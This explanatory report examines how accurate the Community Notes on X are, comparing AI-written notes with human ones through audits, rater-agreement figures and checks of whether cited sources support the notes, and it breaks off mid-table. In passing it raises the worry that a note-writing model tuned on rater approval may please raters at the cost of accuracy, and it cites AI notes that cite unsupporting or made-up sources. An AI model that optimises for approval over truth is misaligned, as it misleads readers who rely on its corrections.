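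Deletion helps when the first few raters spot a false claim, because the note can disappear within about a minute of their ratings, before more contributors see it or take screenshots. But those raters may be wrong, or may dislike a true correction. Because as few as three ratings can trigger deletion, a careful contributor who would have defended the note may never see it.

### Do human raters keep the final say?

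X answers worries about AI writers by saying that people still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues describe human contributors as the "core and ultimate authority" of Community Notes. By this argument, it doesn't matter much if a model is built to please raters, because raters can refuse to approve its notes.

This is true of how notes get published. The Community Writer can't give its own notes helpful status, and most of the notes it submits never reach that status. Human contributors can also write a competing note on any post. In June, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI-proposed note, so people were still covering subjects the AI writers missed or avoided.

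Raters can choose only among the notes that reach them, so they never see the five in six drafts that the Community Writer holds back. They may also have only minutes to defend a note that gets poor early ratings. All writers, human or AI, discard some drafts, but this one account, or a small group of accounts under the same management, now supplies more than half of the notes that readers see.

The people who approve the notes also have much the same weaknesses as the people whose ratings trained the model. If contributors rarely check whether a source supports a note, CN Grok won't learn from their past ratings to avoid bad sources, and contributors won't catch many of the bad sources it cites. Approval is therefore less useful for catching errors that training didn't prevent, because both depend heavily on what the same community notices.

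These notes also get less human attention. The Community Writer submitted 41% of notes but received 22% of ratings, so its average note got about 40% as many ratings as the average note by anyone else. Part of this gap comes from deleting notes early, and a note still needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status. But ten raters are less likely than fifty to include someone who knows how many libraries Alder County closed.

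Human approval would be a stronger safeguard if raters had more help checking the facts. Li and colleagues suggested having one AI attack a note's sources and reasoning while another defends them, with the human rater as judge. This could expose a useless link that most people wouldn't have opened. Both AIs might still miss the same error, especially if they search the same unreliable pages.

All this shows a risk that the Community Writer's notes became less accurate as X tuned it, but Miller and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. They measured approval, speed, views and the use of ratings, which can't show whether the notes became more or less accurate.

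X already has notes that could be used to test whether training on ratings makes notes less accurate. When both Grok models produced a note that passed the filters, the Community Writer submitted CN Grok's note, and on a random 10% of posts it could submit Grok 4.20's as well. Independent reviewers could check both notes on those posts, including any that the Deletion Model later removed, without knowing which model wrote which. If CN Grok's notes received more approval but contained more errors, that would be good evidence that training on ratings reduces accuracy. Because both notes had to pass the filters, reviewers would also need a sample of rejected drafts to measure the filters' effect.

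## What outside reviewers found in notes that were shown and notes that were not

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had professional fact-checkers or subject specialists grade a representative sample of AI-written notes on X. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because AI accounts now write more than half of the notes that X shows. Experts have audited notes that people wrote before X allowed AI writers. The evidence on AI-written notes is limited to individual errors that journalists noticed and rumors that researchers followed closely.

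### The audit of vaccine notes

The usual evidence that Community Notes is accurate is a May 2024 JAMA study of COVID-19 vaccine notes. Researchers led from the University of California San Diego collected notes from December 12, 2022, to December 12, 2023. Of 45,783 notes, 657 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination, according to *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, a summary from the senior author's institute, the Qualcomm Institute. Evaluators working with an infectious disease physician and a virologist graded a random sample for topic, accuracy and source credibility. The sample had 205 notes, according to *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service.

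The evaluators rated 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate (about 200 notes), 2% partially accurate (four) and 0.5% inaccurate (one). "Partially accurate" meant that the note dealt with a conclusion scientists still debated. The notes were attached to posts that averaged just over a million views, so they appear to be notes that X displayed. If so, the 97.5% applies only to notes shown to readers, not to all the notes contributors proposed.

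This is strong evidence about human-written notes on one subject. But X admitted its first AI writer more than 20 months after the sample ended, and vaccines are a fairly easy subject. Someone writing about them can draw on a large medical literature and official safety data, while someone checking an hour-old video has no comparable sources. Nimit Desai, who co-wrote the study, said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". Health was also the subject on which Li and Bakker's AI writer had its biggest lead with raters. AI-written vaccine notes might therefore do just as well in an audit, but that result wouldn't show how accurate AI writers are about elections or wars.

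The evaluators also found that 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones, such as major news outlets, and 7% relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids. These grades describe the kind of source, not whether it supports the note.

### How often expert reviewers agree

Auditors have no answer key for notes, so they rely on reviewers' judgment. One way to test that judgment is to measure how often reviewers independently reach the same verdict. In the vaccine study, reviewers initially agreed on accuracy for 96% of the notes, on topic for 90% and on source credibility for 87%, according to CIDRAP.

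The 96% looks best but is the least informative, because nearly every note got the same grade. Two reviewers who each called 97.5% of notes accurate at random, without reading them, would agree about 95% of the time. A standard correction for this, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

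A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values below are approximate because they are based on the assumption that each reviewer gave each grade as often as it appears in the final results.

| Judgment | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 90% | 40% | 0.83 |
| Source credibility | 87% | 44% | 0.77 |
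| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | about 0.2 |

The reviewers initially disagreed about the accuracy of roughly eight notes, more than the five they finally rated as less than entirely accurate. The main result still holds, because even if all eight were added to those five, about 94% of the notes would be entirely accurate. But the study offers little evidence that experts agree on which notes are wrong, and an audit comparing the error rates of two AI writers would depend on that agreement.

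Professional fact-checkers agree much less about news articles. In Allen's crowd experiment, three of them put an article in the same category only 49.3% of the time. In Godel's, one professional matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. A short note should be easier to judge, since it contains only a few claims and leaves less room to argue over whether the whole is "false" or merely "misleading". Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI-written notes.

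When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer can distort the measured error rate. Suppose 30 of an AI writer's 1,000 notes are inaccurate. A reviewer catches 80% of those, but also wrongly marks 5% of the accurate notes as inaccurate. The reviewer will flag 24 inaccurate notes and about 49 accurate ones, and report an error rate of about 7% when the true rate is 3%. Now suppose a second, equally good reviewer works independently, and a note counts as inaccurate only if both flag it. That leaves about 19 inaccurate notes and two accurate ones. Requiring agreement removes nearly all the false alarms, but the reported error rate is now about 2%, which is too low.

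### What X has said about its own reviewers

X's public statement about accuracy has this second kind of bias. In the *Introduction* to its Community Notes guide, X says that professional reviewers rated most notes in its pilot highly for accuracy and that "it has been rare to find a note that reviewers agree is inaccurate". A note that one reviewer called false and another called true would not count as inaccurate by this standard.

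The statement may well be right, but X gives no figures with it. X also doesn't say how many notes were reviewed, what qualifications the reviewers had or what "highly" means, so nobody outside the company can compare the statement with the vaccine study or repeat the review on AI notes.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the bridging algorithm, doesn't give these figures either. The researchers, who were staff at what was then Twitter, set out to select notes that were both "objectively informative" and widely seen as helpful, and they defined an informative note by its effect on readers. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the claim in the post. By this definition, a convincing but false note under a true post could also be informative. They acknowledge that notes are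 "not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

Their appendix contains something close to a small accuracy check. They had a strict policy against misinforming survey participants, so they removed notes with factual errors on matters of broad public interest. For the April survey, they started with 103 notes that scored at least 0.3. They dropped 54 for reasons such as a deleted post or missing context, and three more for factual errors, which left 46. If the reasons for dropping the 54 were unrelated to accuracy, three of the remaining 49 notes, or about 6%, contained a serious error.

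That is more than double the share of vaccine notes that fell short of full accuracy, though three notes are far too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. Some of the 49 also scored below the 0.4 needed for public display. The removals matter for interpreting the survey because its measured benefits come from notes that staff had already screened for known errors, and ordinary readers of Community Notes don't get that screening.

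X appears to have published no results from professional reviewers since it began allowing AI writers. In their 2026 paper on the Community Writer, Miller and colleagues cite the vaccine study as evidence that Community Notes is accurate, but people wrote all the notes in that study.

### A review of the most popular notes

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, examined the 50 notes with the most helpful ratings in a dataset covering March 2024 to March 2025 (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). They graded each note "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on X's five criteria: good sources, clarity, addressing the post's claim, important context and neutral language.

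Most of the notes met the standard for neutral language, and over three quarters met those for clarity, context and addressing the claim. Sources were weaker. Only 64% of the notes cited a broad range of reliable references, so about 18 of the 50 fell at least partly short. These were the notes that raters liked most, so a note can evidently get a very high number of helpful ratings without excellent sources.

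The five criteria don't include whether the note is true, so the false note about three library closures in Alder County could get full marks. The review is useful for measuring whether expert readers agree with raters about helpfulness, but it can't serve as an accuracy audit.

De la Fuente and colleagues also found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated sites, including RT and Sputnik, in notes with helpful status. This is a reason to look more closely at those notes, but some may have linked to a propaganda site to show where a false claim came from.

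### Errors that raters stopped

The 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) regarded AI note writers as a tool that could support their work but not replace it. The paper reports their opinions, not verdicts on a sample of notes. Evidence about errors comes mainly from the Tow Center's work for CJR, which found many AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context.

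In the best-known error, Zesty Walnut Grackle, that autumn's top contributor, wrote a note that misdated the Boston protest video. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and the BBC both established that the video showed the "No Kings" protest of October 2025. The account eventually corrected itself and included a screenshot of its mistaken note.

Raters never approved the note, but contributors can see unapproved notes, and X counted roughly 1.3 million contributors the following month. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, could not remember an earlier case of a false note spreading by screenshot before raters had finished with it. Keeping a note from public display therefore limits the harm from an error but does not fully prevent it.

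Other AI notes got basic facts about the US president wrong. One said that an incident involving immigration agents in September 2025 had happened "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and cited ABC News. Another called Trump a private citizen. The models probably relied on training data from before Trump's second term. Raters kept both notes from being shown.

Almost any rater could catch these two errors without opening a link. The cases show that raters stop some AI errors, but they are little evidence of whether raters stop errors that take research to detect.

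They also can't provide an error rate, because CJR doesn't report how many notes its researchers read to find them. Even a full count of rejected notes would miss the errors in notes that raters approved.

### Fifty-one accurate notes that X never showed

The rumor about Spencer Pratt and the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election is the most thoroughly documented case of the opposite problem. After the June 2 primary, posts claimed that a new batch of about 24,000 votes contained none for Pratt, the prominent conservative candidate. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, explains that the Associated Press's automated feed added new totals for one group of candidates 60 seconds before Pratt's group, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

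DiResta examined the public data on June 10 and found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the rumor, citing sources that included the county's official results, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 reached helpful status.

Nearly all the notes had enough ratings but no consensus, according to Social Media Lab's NoteTracker, which separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings. AI accounts had written 13 of the accurate notes, and these stalled along with the human-written ones.

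The evidence was also clear. The US attorney in Los Angeles, who was part of the Trump administration's own Justice Department, reviewed the county's records and said that every candidate had received votes in every update. DiResta concludes that when one political side is strongly motivated to believe a claim, its raters can in effect block a correction. DiResta thinks a shortage of raters from one side is an unlikely explanation for posts with so many views. Such shortages can occur because raters on a post tend to come from the people who saw it.

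Helpful status could not distinguish accurate notes from false ones here, because neither kind received it. Raters did give not-helpful status to at least one false note, which said only that Grok had called the post correct.

X's AI also made a mistake on the original viral post. Grok's collaborative note said that the results "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes", citing NBC News and Wikipedia. The screenshot was genuine and matched what news sites had briefly displayed, so it would have passed an authenticity check, but Grok mistook a one-minute delay in the feed for a result. Grok corrected later versions once better information was available, and the erroneous versions never reached helpful status. The same strict requirement for agreement that held back this misleading AI note also held back 51 accurate notes.

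ISD found a similar pattern beyond that one rumor, around the 2024 US elections. De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 proposed notes that had drawn the most votes and judged 11 of them to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published only two of the 25, so at least nine of the 11 sound notes were hidden despite having plenty of ratings. The sample is small and consists of the most contested notes, so we can't infer from it how often this happens to ordinary ones.

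DiResta has since run an AI writer for election rumors and reports the same difficulty. An accurate correction in neutral language, DiResta says, is "no guarantee that raters will publish it".

### No note, or no approval?

Two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no Community Note. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that only 13 posts carried a note, which implies a sample of about 188. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

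A post can lack a visible note because nobody wrote one or because raters didn't approve the ones that were written. NewsGuard's percentage, as reported, combines both cases. The distinction matters for AI writers because they can supply missing notes but can't make raters agree.

ISD separated notes that were shown from notes that were not in two samples of 50 widely seen posts, each from a different crisis in 2024. One sample contained false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The other contained false claims about the identity of the man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July. The table converts ISD's figures to shares of all the posts in each sample.

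| Posts | Note shown | Note written but not shown | No note written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes, 2024 (50 posts) | 10% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Identity of Trump's attacker, 2024 (50 posts) | just over 20% | about 12% | about 67% |
| Los Angeles vote count, 2026 (29 posts) | 0% | 100% | none in the sample |
| Midterm claims, 2026 (about 188 posts) | 6.9% | not separated | not separated |

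DiResta's sample came from the notes data, so it leaves out posts without notes, including any that repeated the Pratt rumor.

X showed a note on about 18% of the posts in the hurricane sample for which someone had written one, compared with about 64% for posts about the attacker's identity. If AI writers had written a note for every post, and raters had approved them at these rates, the share of posts with a visible note would have risen from 10% to 18% for the hurricane and from about 20% to 64% for the attacker's identity. Both projections are probably too high, because posts that nobody tried to correct may have been harder to correct or seen by fewer raters. But they show why more AI notes could help a lot with one rumor and very little with another.

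ISD didn't grade the hidden notes in these two samples, so some of them may have deserved to stay hidden. It also didn't report how many lacked ratings and how many had ratings from only one side. More raters would help with the notes that lacked ratings, but not necessarily with those rated by only one side.

AI writers might also leave a post without a note for several reasons. They can only write about posts in the feeds X gives them, and Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 even the largest feed contained only 73.4% of the posts on which a human note reached helpful status. A new rumor may also have no good source yet. DiResta points out that an AI can easily check when polls close, but someone usually has to find out what happened in a video of a ballot worker doing something odd before an AI can check it.

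A note's status can also change. X's Community Writer deletes notes with poor early ratings, so a reviewer who looks at the post afterward may conclude that nobody wrote one. Other notes can disappear after the public has seen them. ISD describes a case in which an influencer asked their more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a claim that Hurricane Milton was "manufactured". Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note stopped appearing under the post.

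The number of visible notes also depends on when a reviewer counts them. The few hurricane posts that got a visible note waited a median of 46 hours, compared with 15.6 hours across ISD's wider set of posts with notes. A reviewer who counted after one day would have found fewer notes than one who counted after a week, though most of the views had probably come in the first few hours.

### Which subjects get notes

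Most visible notes are not about election rumors or crises, where fact-checks are most obviously needed. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted about 27,000 notes by subject. Politics and conflict made up 22%, social and civil issues 9%, health 8%, conspiracy theories 4%, and disasters and breaking events 3%. Together, these hard news subjects made up 46% of notes, or 52% when analysts sorted notes by hand, so the split between hard news and other subjects is roughly even. The notes on conspiracy theories mostly dealt with fringe subjects such as the flat earth and the moon landing, while claims of stolen elections were less likely to get a note.

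These shares describe the notes that X showed. Politics could have a small share because few people write political notes or because few such notes win approval. Data from the R Street Institute suggest that low approval is at least part of the reason. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 5.7% of human-written political notes reached helpful status, compared with 11.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. AI writers did better on both topics, at 15.8% and 22.2%. R Street sorted the notes by keywords and did not check their accuracy, so its data do not rule out that political notes contain more errors.

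Lucas Graves, who studies the fact-checking movement at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Poynter (2025) that contributors rely heavily on professional fact-checks, but that the need for agreement keeps many notes citing them from being shown. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked, and found notes on 20.5% of those on X and 3.0% of those on Instagram. The figure for X is about three times NewsGuard's 6.9%, probably in part because NewsGuard looked only at election claims.

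X also shows notes on posts that professional fact-checkers wouldn't check. In a sample from the 2024 US election, Indicator's *Faked Up 26* found that only 67% of helpful notes were on posts with a checkable claim. Of the posts with such a claim, 29% carried a helpful note. A note can be accurate and still add nothing to the system's value as a fact-checker, and an audit that graded only accuracy would count it as a success.

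Meta's version has the same problem. Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*. About a quarter were about US politics, and some corrected politicians, whom Meta had previously exempted from fact-checking. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context. Meta publishes only a feed of notes that raters found helpful, so outsiders can't tell whether a false post on Facebook or Instagram has no note because nobody wrote one or because raters rejected one.

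## Checking whether the cited sources support the note

The vaccine audit graded the type of source each note cited, and ISD graded how reliable the references were. Neither reported whether the cited page supports what the note says. Checking that requires opening the page and comparing it with the note.

There are four possible checks on a source, each more demanding than the one before.

| Check | Question | What it takes |
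|---|---|---|
| Link | Does the page open? | A simple program |
| Reputation | Is the site generally reliable? | A published list of site ratings |
| Topic | Is the page about the subject of the note? | A quick look at the page |
| Support | Does the page back up what the note says? | A careful reading of both |

Only a check of whether the cited sources support the note measures grounding. X's admission test for AI writers checks the links but not whether the linked pages support the note. Li and Bakker's AI writer checked its finished notes for working links, length and their score from X's ClaimOpinion model, so no step compared the final wording with the cited pages.

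### A note that fails only the support check

The invented note that cites the library's opening hours fails the topic check, and anyone who clicks the link will notice, but real failures can be harder to spot.

One post repeated a doctor's claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused a spike in cancer. *Beyond the Crowd* quotes a contributor's note on the post: "There has actually been a decline in cancer rates since covid-19 began." The note linked to a study on PubMed, the US government's index of medical research.

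The link leads to a real study of cancer during the pandemic, listed on PubMed, a reputable site. The study found that cancer *diagnoses* fell by 7.3% overall, dropping sharply from March 2020 and then slowly returning toward normal week by week. A person with cancer who puts off seeing a doctor still has it, so the study doesn't show that cancer became less common. A rater who clicked the link and saw a medical abstract reporting a "decline in cancer cases" could easily have missed the difference between fewer diagnoses and less cancer.

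### Grounding is not accuracy

A note can pass the support check and still be wrong. For example, the invented note about three library closures passes all four checks because it repeats a mistake in the newspaper it cites.

This happens with respectable sources too. In 2021, *Circulation*, a journal of the American Heart Association, published an abstract that linked COVID-19 vaccines to a higher risk of heart disease. The journal later corrected it, according to *New 'Study' Does NOT Warn That COVID-19 Vaccines 'Dramatically Increase' Risk* (Ford, 2021). Before the correction, a note could have summarized the abstract faithfully and still misled readers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) therefore treats whether a source is good enough for its intended use as a separate question. An abstract may be enough to show that researchers are studying a risk, but not that the risk is real.

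A true statement can also have a bad source or none. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scored the factuality of claims in chatbot answers. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, claims supported only by a page that ChatGPT had found but not cited averaged 3.33, and claims not supported by any page it had found averaged 2.84. Claims were evidently more accurate when the search had found a supporting page, but whether ChatGPT cited that page mattered much less.

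### What site ratings can show

The reputation check is easy to run on thousands of notes. Li and Bakker used Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades websites, to look up the sites that AI and human notes cited. On its scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' sources 3.21. On a second set of ratings, which combines six expert lists on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI writer's sources scored 0.787 and the human writers' sources 0.752.

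The difference is real but small. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-cited source would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human-cited one about 57% of the time.

Li and Bakker also found ratings for only 58% of the 2,436 links in AI notes and 38% of the 1,637 links in human notes, so the human average describes a minority of what people cited. Many of the unrated links went to social media. X itself appeared as a source in 18.7% of human notes and 4.2% of AI notes, and in 2.6% of human notes the X link led to Grok. A link to X might lead to the full version of a misleadingly cut video, which is the best evidence possible, or to another person repeating a rumor. If all links were rated, the gap between AI and human sources could be larger, smaller, or reversed.

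A site rating also applies to every page on the site, so the library service's opening hours would score the same as its annual report. These figures are decent evidence that this AI writer chose reputable sites, which fits with raters more often tagging its notes as citing good sources. But the figures don't measure whether the cited pages supported the notes.

*Beyond the Crowd* gives an example of an AI choosing a reputable page that doesn't address the relevant issue. In response to a post praising Kenya's new health insurance fund, a human contributor had cited reporting on delays in registering patients and paying claims. OpenAI's o3 model, searching on its own, chose a general overview of the law that created the fund.

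### Health notes that raters approved

That example comes from tests of CrowdNotes+, a system that uses AI to write and grade health notes. The same study examined how well existing notes matched their sources, using 634 health notes with helpful status and 634 with not-helpful status, all with working links. People wrote all of these notes, since they date from before September 2025, when X admitted its first AI writers.

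An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, first decided whether the note's sources helped readers evaluate the post, which the study calls relevance. If they did, it then decided whether the note distorted them. The study calls this correctness, but it measures grounding, because the judge compared the note only with the sources it cited.

| Notes | Passed relevance | Passed relevance and correctness |
|---|---|---|
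| 634 with helpful status | 89.3% (566) | 75.2% (477) |
| 634 with not-helpful status | 71.5% (453) | 44.3% (281) |

By this measure, about a quarter of the notes raters approved had a problem with their sources. The sources were irrelevant in 68 notes and relevant but misrepresented in 89. Two experts reviewed those 89 and sorted the errors into claims the source didn't support, misreadings of the source, and conclusions broader than the evidence allowed.

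If the judge was right, the share of well-grounded notes was 1.7 times as high among approved notes as among rejected ones, so raters' verdicts carry some information about grounding. This doesn't necessarily mean raters open the links, because careful writers may both choose better sources and write notes that people like. The comparison also leaves out undecided notes, which are the great majority.

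### The irrelevant heart-disease link

The study's example of an irrelevant source is less clear-cut than it looks. A post said the American Heart Association (AHA) had warned that 90% of vaccinated people now had an irreversible heart condition. A contributor's note cited a press release on the AHA's website, and raters found the note helpful. The AI judge rejected it because the page gave only general information about heart disease and didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines.

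Birdwatch Archive (2024) very probably contains the same note, written on May 17, 2024. The note says the post credits the AHA with finding that a vaccine harmed 90% of the people who got it, adds "This is false", and gives that one link. It reached helpful status about four hours later.

According to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2024), the AHA said in a statement the following week that the false story misused its 2023 paper on how heart disease, kidney disease, diabetes and obesity overlap, and that neither the paper nor its press release mentions vaccines. So the contributor had linked to the document that the story misreported. The lack of any mention of vaccines on that page is the evidence for the note, although the judge counted it against the note.

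The judge still had a point, since the note never explains this and a reader who clicks may be puzzled. Another note on the same story, also in Birdwatch Archive, cites the same page but explains that the AHA's paper gives a name to a combination of conditions and has nothing to do with vaccines. That note is easy to check against the page. Any note saying that an organization never said something is harder to check, because no sentence on the page will confirm it.

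### How far to trust the 75%

The software gave the judge only one passage from each source, 512 tokens long (roughly 400 words). It picked the passage for its similarity to the post, not the note. If the sentence that supported the note was outside that passage, the judge may have failed a sound note.

The judge could also have missed some bad sourcing. It was asked whether the note distorted the passage, and a note can add a claim that the passage never mentions without distorting it. Three annotators endorsed 97 of 100 correctness judgments, but they could see the judge's answer and reasoning, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judge was right. The true share of approved notes with bad sourcing could be well above or below a quarter.

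The short passages matter even more when the study compares human and AI notes. Using the same sources as the human contributors, GPT-4.1 wrote notes that passed both checks 87.9% of the time, against 75.2% for the human notes. But the AI notes had a large advantage because GPT-4.1 wrote them from the same passages the judge later used to grade them, while human contributors could have relied on any part of the page. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, but notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about as well, so bias toward its own notes is probably not the main reason for the gap.

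An example showcased in the study suggests that the judge could be lenient. Given the cancer study, GPT-4.1 explained the fall in diagnoses far better than the human note did, but it also wrote that there is "no evidence" that COVID-19 vaccines have increased cancer rates. That may well be true, but a count of cancer diagnoses during the pandemic can't establish it, so the claim needs a different source.

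### Did raters mistake fluency for accuracy?

*Beyond the Crowd* concludes that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigor. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The researchers never varied how fluent the notes were or measured whether the badly sourced notes were better written. They found approved notes that failed the judge's checks and inferred that raters had approved them for their fluency.

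Raters might instead have approved those notes without opening the links, or because they already knew the post was false. The last explanation fits the heart-disease note better than the study's explanation does. The note is clumsily worded ("This tweet claims the American Heart Association has a research result") but true, so raters who approved it were right about its accuracy, whatever they thought of its source.

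The last stage of CrowdNotes+ can't settle the matter either. It grades helpfulness with HealthJudge, a model trained on raters' past verdicts and the text of the notes, without their links. HealthJudge therefore predicts how raters would judge a note, including any bias they have toward smooth writing. It approved 464 of the 477 notes rated helpful that reached it, so nearly all the disagreement with raters came from GPT-4.1's two checks.

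Researchers could test this directly by writing each note in a polished and a clumsy version, pairing each version with a page that supports it and one that doesn't, and showing each rater only one of the four combinations. If polish raised approval and the page made no difference, the study's conclusion would be right. If neither made much difference, raters would probably be judging the notes by what they already believed.

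### Precision and recall in AI answers

Several studies have checked whether the sources cited by chatbots and research assistants support their answers. The results depend partly on which measure is used. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements that a cited source supports.

If a note makes three statements and its only link supports one of them, its precision is 100% and its recall is 33%. If a note makes one statement and only one of its three links supports it, its precision is 33% and its recall is 100%. Extra claims therefore tend to lower recall, and extra links tend to lower precision. Li and Bakker's AI notes had more chances for both kinds of error because they were longer than the human notes and averaged 1.5 links rather than 1.2.

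Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to recall in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits a medical answer into statements and checks each one against the sources the answer gives. They ran it on five models and 1,200 questions. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that even for GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

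Those two figures describe the same answers. If each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with two statements is fully supported only 49% of the time. An AI note writer will likewise score lower if a study counts fully supported notes instead of supported statements.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade 2,709 answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The answers came from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. At least 11% of answers therefore had a significant sourcing problem without a significant accuracy problem, which is another sign that the two need separate measurement. The sourcing figure includes answers with no sources at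 all, and it ranged from 15% for Copilot and Perplexity to 72% for Gemini. In one case, Gemini attributed its information to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of it.

Newer models still do much better on the easy checks than on the hard one. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and then tested each citation. These are five of the results.

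| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Of these five, GPT-5.4 did best on the link check and second best on topical relevance, but fewer than half of its citations supported the text. Ranking by the link check alone would have put it above Claude Opus 4.5.

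The last column may be too harsh. The software assumed that a link at the end of a passage was meant to support every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own, and an AI judge did the grading. Research reports are also harder to source than notes. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of its citations supported their claims, compared with 17% when it could make 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. A 280-character note needs only a source or two, so the two-call results are probably the better guide, though even in those, about one citation in five didn't support its claim.

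Some support figures are too high because they cover only pages that exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses AI systems cited were made up. If one citation in ten has a made-up address and 90% of the existing pages support their statements, only 81% of all citations support their statements. X's link check should catch most made-up addresses in notes, although an AI writer can pass it with two dead links among its 50 latest notes.

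None of these studies graded notes on X, and none traced a claim far enough to establish whether it was true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

### Official pages that machines can't read

An AI writer sometimes cites a poor source because it can't open a better one. DiResta's election-rumor bot has this problem with social platforms as well as government websites. An election official may explain an incident in a Facebook post that any person can read but the bot can't. The bot can read posts on X only if its operator pays for access.

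Some answers aren't online yet. On Election Day, election officials have little time to update a website for every rumor. In 2020, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a page called Rumor Control that answered viral claims quickly, and DiResta describes it as highly useful. Without a similar service, the bot depends on secondhand accounts, which are often good evidence but add a step where someone can make a mistake.

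Blocked pages also distort the checks. Onweller and colleagues counted a page that blocked their software as a failed link, even though a person might have opened it without trouble. Suppose a program checks 100 notes, 20 of which cite pages that block it, and finds support for 72 of the other 80. The reported share of supported notes would be 90% if the 20 were left out, or 72% if they were counted as failures. The true share could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, and someone would have to open the blocked pages to narrow that range.

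An automated check can even favor the worse note. If Alder County's website blocks bots, a correct note that cites the annual report may fail the link check. The note with the wrong number may pass, because it cites a newspaper that any program can open, that probably has a good site rating, and that contains the same number.

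## Checking a note claim by claim

A source check can't catch the wrong number of library closures in the note, because the newspaper the note cites made the same mistake. To catch it, an evaluator has to look for evidence beyond what the note cites. Claim-level evaluation does this for each factual statement separately, so a correct statement can't make up for a wrong one.

The method comes from attempts to grade long chatbot answers. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits a text into short facts and calculates the share that a reference source supports. They tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the reference. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers introduced SAFE, which uses web searches instead of a fixed reference and can therefore grade answers on almost any subject.

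The basic procedure has changed little since then. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses it to grade AI answers to questions about the news. Its software first extracts every statement that might be checkable, then keeps only those that make sense alone, are specific enough to check, contain a single assertion and preserve the meaning of the original text.

### One note, three statements

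Suppose an AI writer proposes this note under the post about 12 closures, with a link to the newspaper story:

"Alder County closed three of its 20 libraries last year, not 12. All three were in towns with another branch. The county also raised its library budget by 4%."

The checker splits the note into three statements and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "Last year" becomes 2025, and "they" becomes the libraries that the county closed. But if the checker replaces "they" with "the three libraries that Alder County closed", the statement about towns repeats the wrong number, and the note loses points twice for one mistake.

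Next, the checker looks for evidence on each statement without starting from the note's link. It helps to search for a question ("How many libraries did Alder County close in 2025?") instead of the statement, because a search for "three libraries closed" will favor pages that repeat the error. The checker then labels each statement as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

| Statement after rewriting | Evidence found | Label |
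|---|---|---|
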